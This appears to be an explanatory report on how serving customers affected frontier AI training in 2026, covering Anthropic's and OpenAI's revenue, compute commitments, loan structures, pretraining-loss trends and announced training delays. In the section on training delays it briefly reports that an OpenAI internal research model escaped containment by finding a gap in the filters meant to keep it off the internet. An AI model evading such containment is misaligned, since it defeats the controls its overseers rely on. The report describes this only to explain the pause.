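In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development. Earning that back at $1.8 billion every four months would have taken 11 months, but Google's Gemini 3 arguably overtook GPT-5 within three. The four-month window is arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-5 drew on older work and some of the spending helped later models. Over the full year, which avoids this problem, OpenAI had $4.3 billion left after running its models but spent $15 billion on research and development.

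Free users accounted for nearly half the cost of running the models. If OpenAI had served only its paying customers, and kept them all, it would have had about $8.6 billion left in 2025. It probably wouldn't have kept them all, since many subscribers start out as free users.

The table compares this with Anthropic's accounts. Research and development includes salaries as well as compute.

| | Revenue | Left after serving | Left after selling and other product costs | Research and development |
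|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August–December 2025 | $6.1 billion | $1.8 billion | −$0.1 billion | about $5 billion (previous four months) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.02 billion | about $1.9 billion |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $13.9 billion | $10.8 billion | $9.7 billion |

(Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as compute, but Anthropic's whole compute bill was only $8.95 billion, so the figure presumably covers all research and development. The $1.9 billion is a fifth of it, because Tom's Hardware puts the growth at about fivefold.)

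In early 2025, Anthropic's customers paid for almost none of its research. A year later they paid for all of it, leaving a surplus of about $1 billion before general overheads. Those overheads turned the surplus into an operating loss of $693 million. OpenAI's products in late 2025 roughly covered the cost of their own chips and staff, so any help they gave to research came from attracting investors.

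### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic calculates that its revenue per dollar spent on all compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That spending includes research chips, which bring in no revenue until a model goes on sale. Revenue per dollar spent on serving paying customers was higher, at $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 in the first half of 2026.

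The two measures differ by serving's share of compute:

revenue / all compute = (revenue / serving compute) × (serving compute / all compute)

Revenue per dollar of total compute spending was $0.50 in the first half of 2025 ($1.14 per serving dollar × the 44% of compute spending that went to serving) and $1.82 a year later ($6.84 × 27%). Revenue per serving dollar rose sixfold, but the overall average rose only 3.6-fold because a larger share of compute went to research. A company could double its overall average by cancelling most of its research, so a high average doesn't always benefit training.

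Neither measure gives the return on one more chip. Spending another dollar on serving would probably bring in less than $6.84, since flat-fee subscribers pay nothing for extra use and new sales might require lower prices. A new research chip might bring in no revenue for a year and then help produce a model that raises revenue on every serving chip.

Comparing changes between periods gives a closer estimate, though the added compute spending still combines serving with research. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $2.29 for each dollar it added to its compute bill. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by only $1.25 per added dollar, partly because Anthropic paid high prices for compute it bought at short notice that summer.

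A compute shortage also raises average revenue per compute dollar. Anthropic said its stock of compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so a surge of customers raised revenue while its compute bill stayed about the same. According to Tom's Hardware, the company warned that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. Revenue per compute dollar would then fall just as researchers were getting more chips.

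### Whether the money bought extra chips

Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its compute spending rose 3.8-fold. That spending had already grown from $433 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025, or 4.1-fold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Investors were paying for most of the research during those years. The surge in revenue therefore changed who paid for Anthropic's compute before it made that spending grow any faster.

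The wait of 12 to 18 months between ordering and delivery explains this. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Anthropic ordered most of the capacity it used in early 2026. Customers who arrived in early 2026 had to share those chips with researchers, and most of the capacity Anthropic ordered because of them will arrive in 2027 or later. Anthropic did increase its orders quickly. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. By early November they had reached about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

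A company can shorten the wait for compute if it pays enough. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, just over half of its compute bill. The other $4.9 billion went to capacity under long contracts. That is less than its total second-quarter bill of $5.6 billion, so it must have bought some short-term compute in the spring too. The third-quarter bill was 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, the first clear rise above the earlier trend of fourfold annual growth, though higher prices account for some of that rise. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

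Investors alone could hardly have kept the old trend going. Fourfold annual growth from $7.3 billion would mean spending about $29 billion in 2026 and $117 billion in 2027, which together exceed the $141.1 billion of capital that Anthropic had raised by the end of September 2026. Investors also provided much of that capital because Anthropic had customers. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it cited annualised revenue of more than $47 billion and planned to use some of the new capital to "expand compute to meet growing demand for Claude".

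Anthropic still hasn't spent most of its investors' money. By the end of June, it had spent only about $9 billion more than it had taken in since its founding, and its cash flow for the half-year was positive, as thezvi points out. Revenue from customers was covering its current bills, and the investors' money backed its orders for later years.

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on its commitments in the 12 months from October 2026 (CNN Chile), almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. It spent $21.7 billion on compute in the previous 12 months. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reports that paying customers use about 25% of capacity. Even if that share doubled, research would get about $35 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute spending in the previous 12 months. This is the best evidence that products can pay for more training compute than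 they use. That conclusion depends on suppliers delivering on time and on how much compute each dollar buys.

### What the companies have promised to pay

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a total of $895.4 billion for Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases. The table lists the largest disclosed contracts, using terms collected by Tom's Hardware and the newer figure for Google.

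| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five years per lease | no, except on default |
| Google | about $121 billion | July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
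| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | partly, if Lambda misses deadlines |

Anthropic must pay the minimums to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the chips. Reuters estimated in September that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total was either non-cancelable or owed regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The current total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, and more than $20 billion with AMD.

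About half of the total, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the first year and $378 billion in the following 39 months, or about $116 billion a year. At the third quarter's $1.72 of revenue per compute dollar, spending that much each year would correspond to about $200 billion in yearly revenue, three times what Anthropic was earning. At the end of June, its customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion more, less than Anthropic's revenue in that quarter alone (Kahn).

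OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that the company has about $750 billion in commitments by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year if most of that falls in the four years after 2026. OpenAI is still private, so it hasn't had to publish contract terms as Anthropic did, and some of its commitments may be easier to postpone than Anthropic's.

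### Borrowing against future customers

AI companies can buy chips with money borrowed against future revenue if lenders are willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's example to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors then lent nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

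Most of the loans pay for chips. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion in stages, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders of $24 billion of this protected debt receive 5.75% interest. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion receive 8.5% because they have no such protection and are repaid last.

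A second set of loans, totaling about $15.2 billion, pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of power for computers. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply their capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' risk if Fluidstack stops paying.

Broadcom's support saves little interest. An extra 2.75 percentage points on $24 billion would cost $660 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The support matters more for how much money is available. Only 13% of the chip debt is backed solely by Anthropic and the value of the chips, so the deal is weaker evidence of faith in Anthropic's customers than the total suggests. Epoch AI makes its claim on the condition that established suppliers are willing to take on part of the risk.

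Those suppliers have less money to spare than they used to. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, Google for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Google can still promise to cover someone else's losses while it is borrowing, because the promise takes no cash today. But it would probably have to pay out during a general slump in AI, when its own revenue from renting chips was falling too.

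Epoch AI published its argument in August, before the autumn fall in AI shares. The argument has held up so far, at least for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November stock market listing despite that fall. Its shares dropped below the listing price but had climbed to 45% above it by early December.

### If customers stop spending more

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue (Nolan), but without them growth would still have been only 52%. A shortage of chips may have held sales back. thezvi also blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with its rivals'. Understanding AI, a newsletter whose author read the whole prospectus, raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell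 which explanation is right.

If Anthropic's revenue stays at the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year, as the pessimists expect, it would have $45 billion a year for compute. That assumes its other costs stay at about $23 billion a year, excluding non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The commitments would exceed the $45 billion by $25 billion in the first year and by about $71 billion a year afterwards. Anthropic could cover the gap until about the middle of 2030 with the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September and the $81 billion from the listing. The extra chips from Google and AMD would make that money run out sooner.

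Research would have more chips during those years, because customers would need about as much compute as they do now while Anthropic's contracts kept delivering new capacity. When demand slows but the company still has plenty of cash, it will tend to use the spare chips for training, since it has to pay for them either way.

Shareholders might not tolerate several years of this. Anthropic could end its leases with SpaceX, and the lost capacity would come out of research, since customers wouldn't have needed it. Anthropic could also cut prices to attract more customers or, if its contracts allow, rent out its chips, as SpaceX did when Grok lost users. In a general slump, though, many companies would be offering spare chips at once, so rents would be low and Anthropic would give up less money by leaving its chips in research.

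A company that runs short of money while customers are still waiting has a reason to move research chips to those customers. Doing so can raise revenue within weeks, and the company may have no other quick source of cash. Training then loses the most compute. If the company is short of customers as well as money, moving chips won't raise revenue, and it has to reduce its total compute wherever its contracts allow.

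OpenAI may be the first to face some version of this choice. It ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI also lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter.

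OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for about three years at the expected rate of spending. But that rate is presumably based on growing revenue, and OpenAI's commitments are much larger. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and the compute bill rose to $190 billion, the gap would use up the $130 billion in less than a year, even before salaries. OpenAI would have to postpone or renegotiate many of its orders long before then, and future training runs would lose those chips regardless of how much customers used its products.

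So far it has mostly tried to bring in more paying business. It expanded its partnerships with Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce, and reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding company Cursor. Its advertising business has grown to $3 billion in annualised revenue. If these efforts succeed, they will use chips that could have gone to research, but they will also help pay for the chips on order.

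Cutting research to save money would be risky for OpenAI because its sales depend so heavily on its latest model. Revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, helped by the popular GPT-6, and stalled after the disappointing GPT-6.2. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to protect its next training run and look for savings elsewhere. Its ability to fund that run depends partly on investors, who have become more nervous. On December 4, after the news of OpenAI's flat revenue, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

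## What happened to frontier training during the 2026 shortage

Research budgets grew through the shortage, but a company can spend more on research and still train a smaller model or finish it late. If serving customers seriously held back frontier training in 2026, the effect should appear as smaller training runs, slower improvement or later releases.

### A run that shrank in 2025

The best-known case of a smaller frontier training run dates from 2025, the year before the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total R&D compute still grew that year.

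Epoch AI's explanation is that training methods changed. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and all other training after pretraining. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute began to improve performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

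OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because experiments on a large model take more time and compute, good post-training data was scarce, and Anthropic's models were already better at coding. Part of the reason was therefore a shortage of compute, mostly for experiments. Customers used about half of OpenAI's compute that year, so they presumably contributed to the shortage. The need to serve them may also have made a small model more attractive, because it costs less to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then "distilled" it by training a small model to imitate it.

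Josh You of Epoch AI made a more direct link to customers in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to keep up the 100-fold trend. He estimated that this would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. He said using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them for inference and experiments.

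His minimum is plausible. To finish in 90 days, each of the 200,000 chips would have to average about 640 trillion operations a second, a third of an H100's 8-bit peak. Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. Inference and the training run together would have left 80,000 GPUs for all other research, compared with 300,000 if OpenAI had had the same chips and no customers. Serving customers therefore helped rule out a run of that size in early 2025, but OpenAI's fleet was also small for it.

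### Guesses about the 2026 models

Estimates for 2026 are much rougher because developers now disclose so little about their training runs. Outsiders have guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train Claude Mythos, which would match the run that OpenAI skipped. Based on You's minimum, that would have taken about 17% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 for three months, or about 11% of OpenAI's. Fleets had grown so quickly that companies could serve customers and still have enough chips for a run of this size.

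But the guess about Mythos is inferred from Anthropic's total supply of compute, so it can't be used to test whether supply limited the run. Mythos is also weak evidence about the shortage itself. Anthropic had the model by February 2026, so most of its training came before that spring's surge in demand.

OpenAI's models are more informative, because the company has published a measure of how good its pretraining is. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (2.5 tokens), and a model that began solving major open problems in mathematics in 2026 had a loss of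 about 0.76 (2.1 tokens).

The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 14 months after GPT-4.5, with pretraining that was roughly as good. Loss then fell a long way by GPT-6.2 in November. A company can lower loss with more compute or with better methods, so these figures don't show whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted.

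### Faster progress in a shortage

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A shortage that took compute away from pretraining should have slowed the decline.

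The factor of seven depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets values from four to ten with different fits. The earlier line is also unusually flat because OpenAI made little progress in pretraining for almost three years. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average, and the recent pace is less than three times that. Zvi mentions two further doubts. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Zvi thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

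OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing some of the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a more specific explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and began using compute it had not been putting into large runs. If gw is right, the earlier slump in pretraining came from technical trouble rather than from customers' demand for compute. OpenAI would also have done one or more large pretraining runs in the middle of the shortage, since gw puts only five or six months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2.

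Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened out as OpenAI's had. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

Capability scores also kept rising. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the trend. GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169 about two months earlier, and a five-point gain would have taken more than four months at the usual pace.

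One record is weak evidence of an acceleration, and METR sees no break in the index in early 2026 matching the one in OpenAI's loss. There is better evidence for an earlier acceleration, which Epoch AI dates to the arrival of reasoning models, well before the shortage. However, one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

The strongest claim of faster progress concerns Anthropic. METR examined internal data there, interviewed staff, and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the evidence from public models alone is weaker, because it also fits a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63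 times as steep also fits well. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the jump may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

METR thinks AI's help with research caused most of the speed-up, but outsiders can't check its evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks, where any effect of scarce compute would presumably appear. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

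Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations predicted. That is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations, but it doesn't show whether more compute would have helped.

### How better methods can hide a shortage

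GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was still better at many useful tasks, so rising scores don't rule out a shortage of training compute. Suppose an index rises 7 points whenever a company triples either its training compute or the efficiency of its methods. In an ordinary year it triples both, and the index rises 14 points. The next year the company uses all its new chips to serve customers, but its researchers make their methods nine times as efficient. The index again rises 14 points, so the chart shows no slowdown, but the gain is a third smaller than the 21 points it would have been if training compute had tripled as usual.

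A company could give reinforcement learning too little compute while its loss curve improved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss doesn't depend on that stage at all.

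Reinforcement learning can use the same chips as customers, so it should lose compute to them before pretraining does. Loss would then fall faster while capability scores stayed on trend, which fits the odd pattern of 2026 rather well and matches what METR found for OpenAI. But METR's researchers suggest a different explanation, that models vary in how well they use longer answers and OpenAI's models have gained more from this skill at some times than at others. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for safety, which would have had the same effect as losing chips to customers. Nobody has published the data needed to tell these explanations apart.

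Benchmarks are not becoming a better guide either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Training delays and the reasons companies gave

AI companies announced several delays to training in 2026, and gave safety or security as the reason each time.

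| Date | What the company delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | two weeks | to strengthen security and monitoring |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned frontier run | no end date given | to gather more evidence of alignment first |
| September | training of OpenAI's most powerful models | unclear | a model escaped a restricted training environment |
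| November | pretraining of Anthropic's next model | at least six weeks, to January | security and alignment |

In its August statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It pointed to a security incident during evaluation work involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities under OpenAI's rules. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* adds that smaller-scale training continued while a large reinforcement learning run was on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety.

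The September pause followed a separate incident on September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Some observers suspected a less noble motive. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) raised the possibility that the companies were "simply out of compute capacity". OpenAI was certainly short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because existing ones were using Astra so heavily.

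The two events came only weeks apart, but safety was probably the main reason for the hold. If OpenAI had put off its largest run to serve customers, it should have had chips for new subscribers in September. It may have used those chips for smaller runs and safety work, or demand for Astra may have been too large even with them. OpenAI's statements also describe specific incidents that embarrassed the company, which would be an unusual way to disguise a shortage. The shortage would still have made the hold easier, because OpenAI had plenty of other uses for the chips.

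Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, according to The Indian Express (2026). On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, which is probably the same delay. He said that no particular incident had caused it and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

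Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company kept releasing products throughout. The article still accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The timing is also evidence against a hidden chip shortage. Anthropic was under more pressure in the summer, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, than in November, when chip rents were easing and its long-term contracts were delivering more capacity.

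Postponing a run also frees compute. If this run was going to use a fifth of Anthropic's capacity, delaying it six weeks freed about $900 million worth of chip time at the third quarter's rate of spending. Anthropic could use that time for experiments, safety research or customers. A company that delays training for safety may therefore serve more customers during the delay, and an outsider who saw only that chips had been reassigned would wrongly conclude that commercial demand had crowded out training.

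None of this rules out delays that companies never announced. Companies have more reason to announce a safety pause, which makes them look responsible, than a training run that started late because customers were using the chips, which would look like bad planning.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

OpenAI has claimed that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos both for safety and because it lacked the compute to serve the model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and that doing so probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead (Tech Trenches).

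OpenAI's claim is plausible, because Anthropic was already limiting its subscribers in March and the wait ended about a month after Anthropic leased Colossus 1. As a competitor, OpenAI had a motive to make the claim, but Altman had said much the same about OpenAI's own unreleased models a year earlier.

Later releases support Anthropic's explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it to everyone, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has weaker safeguards (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both need about the same compute to serve, so restricting only Mythos saves few chips. Safety was therefore probably a real reason in the spring too, when Anthropic presumably had not finished such safeguards.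 A shortage of compute could also have been a reason.

Even if OpenAI is right that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve Mythos widely, products did not hold back training in this case. Anthropic had already trained Mythos. Limiting its release kept chips available for research, which had at least two thirds of the company's compute in the first half of 2026, and staff could use the model before customers did. "Lack of compute" would then mean that Anthropic preferred to use its compute for something else. Training would suffer later and indirectly, through the revenue Anthropic gave up during those months.

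### Comparing 2026 with the year before

During the 2026 shortage, OpenAI's pretraining improved faster than before, and the best capability scores stayed on trend or rose above it. These results rule out the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, that customers brought frontier progress to a halt. But comparing 2025 with 2026 can't show how much better the models would have been with fewer customers and the same chips, because demand, chip supply and training methods also changed.

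Companies faced different amounts of demand, so comparing them gives a little evidence about whether demand slowed training. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, much faster than OpenAI's. If demand were the main thing slowing training, Anthropic should have fallen behind, but it took the record in November. However, its research compute had also grown about fivefold, so it was hardly short of compute for research. SpaceX's AI lab was closest to the opposite case, with hundreds of thousands of chips and a shrinking number of users. Grok still fell behind, which suggests that plentiful chips and falling demand are not enough to keep a lab at the frontier, although labs can fall behind for many reasons.

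It is also early to look for damage. A large final training run takes three or four months by outside estimates, with experiments before it and safety testing after it. If researchers lost chips in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's demand was growing fastest, the effect would have reached customers in the summer or autumn. thezvi mentions a period of weaker Anthropic models when explaining the company's slower third quarter, but Anthropic was also holding models back for safety that year. Any experiments companies cancelled in the autumn would mostly affect models due in 2027.

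## Forecasts of the timing and size of future training runs

Forecasters usually estimate the size of a future training run by multiplying a company's total compute by the share used for training and by the fraction of that share used for the largest run. Serving customers can reduce the share available for training, but the revenue can pay for more total compute.

### Turning a lower share into a delay

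Suppose a company's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and training's share of it drops once, from s₀ to s₁. The company can still do every run it had planned, but it has to wait d years for growth to make up for the lost share:

s₁ × g^d = s₀

Taking logarithms gives

d = ln(s₀/s₁) / ln(g)

If training's share of compute drops from 40% to 20%, training runs are delayed by six months if compute grows fourfold a year, or nine months if it grows 2.5-fold. Later runs are delayed by the same amount, because training compute still grows at the same rate after the drop.

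If the share of a company's compute used for training keeps falling, the delays get longer with each larger run. Suppose the share falls by a quarter every year while total compute grows fourfold. Training compute then grows only threefold a year, so the company needs 25 months instead of 20 to reach a run ten times larger, and 50 months instead of 40 to reach one a hundred times larger. After four years, training would have fallen from 40% of compute to under 13%, so the decline probably couldn't last much longer than that.

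The formula also shows that if total compute grows fourfold a year, the compute used for training shrinks only if training's share of the total halves in less than six months. If the share takes exactly six months to halve, training compute stays level, and any slower decline leaves room for it to grow.

The growth of a company's compute depends partly on its customers. Suppose its compute would grow 2.5-fold a year without extra customers and 3.5-fold a year with them, but serving them would halve the share used for training over two years. Training compute would then grow 6.1-fold over those two years with the extra customers and 6.25-fold without them, so the delay to training would be negligible.

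Changes so far in the share of compute that companies use for R&D imply short delays at most. OpenAI's R&D share, which includes experiments, fell from about 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025, while its fleet grew 4.5-fold. Its research is therefore about three months behind where it would have been with a constant share. Anthropic's share rose between early 2025 and early 2026, which moved its research forward by about two months.

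Gan's model also assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. In it, halving the research share delays an 18-month programme by four months instead of the formula's six, because a company that loses half its research compute keeps the progress it has already made and falls behind gradually. A five-year programme would finish 5.8 months late, and the delay for longer programmes would approach six months.

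### What forecasters mean by training

The most detailed forecast is Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Dean expects the leading company to use 40% of its compute for training runs through 2026 and 20% by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, adopt these shares but assume 30% for 2028, because they think 20% relies on an aggressive view of how far AI will automate research. They also report the shares from *GATE*, a model of the world economy, which fall from 90% in 2024 to 70% by 2028.

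| Forecast and what it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, training runs | 40% | 40% | 30%, falling to 20% | no figure |
| Dean, all research and development | 68% | 70% | 77%, rising to 83% | no figure |
| Dean, serving customers | 30% | 28% | 20%, falling to 13% | no figure |
| Kumar and Manning, training of released models | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| *GATE*, all training | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

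The second row adds data generation, experiments and the AI that helps researchers to Dean's figure for training runs. In this forecast, the training share falls to 20% of the company's compute, while experiments grow from 5% to 35%. The share used to serve customers also falls, by more than half, so the drop in the training share is not evidence that products will crowd out training.

GATE divides compute only between training and inference, with no separate category for experiments. Kumar and Manning suggest that this could explain part of the gap between 90% and 40%. GATE's shares also describe the whole world's compute, not one company's. The five leading developers had between 35% and 50% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used half to two thirds of that for research, it would be about a fifth to a third of the world's compute. Other organisations train models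 too, but probably not enough to bring the total to 70%.

Kumar and Manning use the shares to estimate how many models will exceed the size thresholds in AI regulations. They assume that compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, an average that gives Dean's figure of 3.4-fold for a leading company three times the weight of the 6.3-fold growth they find in past training. They multiply total compute by the training share and divide the result among models of different sizes, with the largest taking between 5% and 50%. Their median forecast is 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 27 above 10²⁷.

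With GATE's shares, the medians rise to 105 and 40. More than doubling the training share adds few models above 10²⁶ because the largest run in each later year takes a fixed fraction of training compute. A higher share therefore mostly makes models larger, and the count rises only when this pushes a model past the threshold. These two medians may be wrong, because the paper reports the same set of results for an unrelated test and one of the two must be a copying error. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

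Forecasters disagree about whether training's share of compute will fall. S&P Global (2026) expects yearly infrastructure revenue from inference to grow from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, and revenue from training and fine-tuning from $127 billion to $336 billion. Inference would overtake training in 2027, and training's share of the combined revenue would drop from 56% to 39% by 2030. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an equal drop in training's share of compute would delay a training run of a given size by about five months. But these figures cover the whole industry, including the many businesses that run models without training any.

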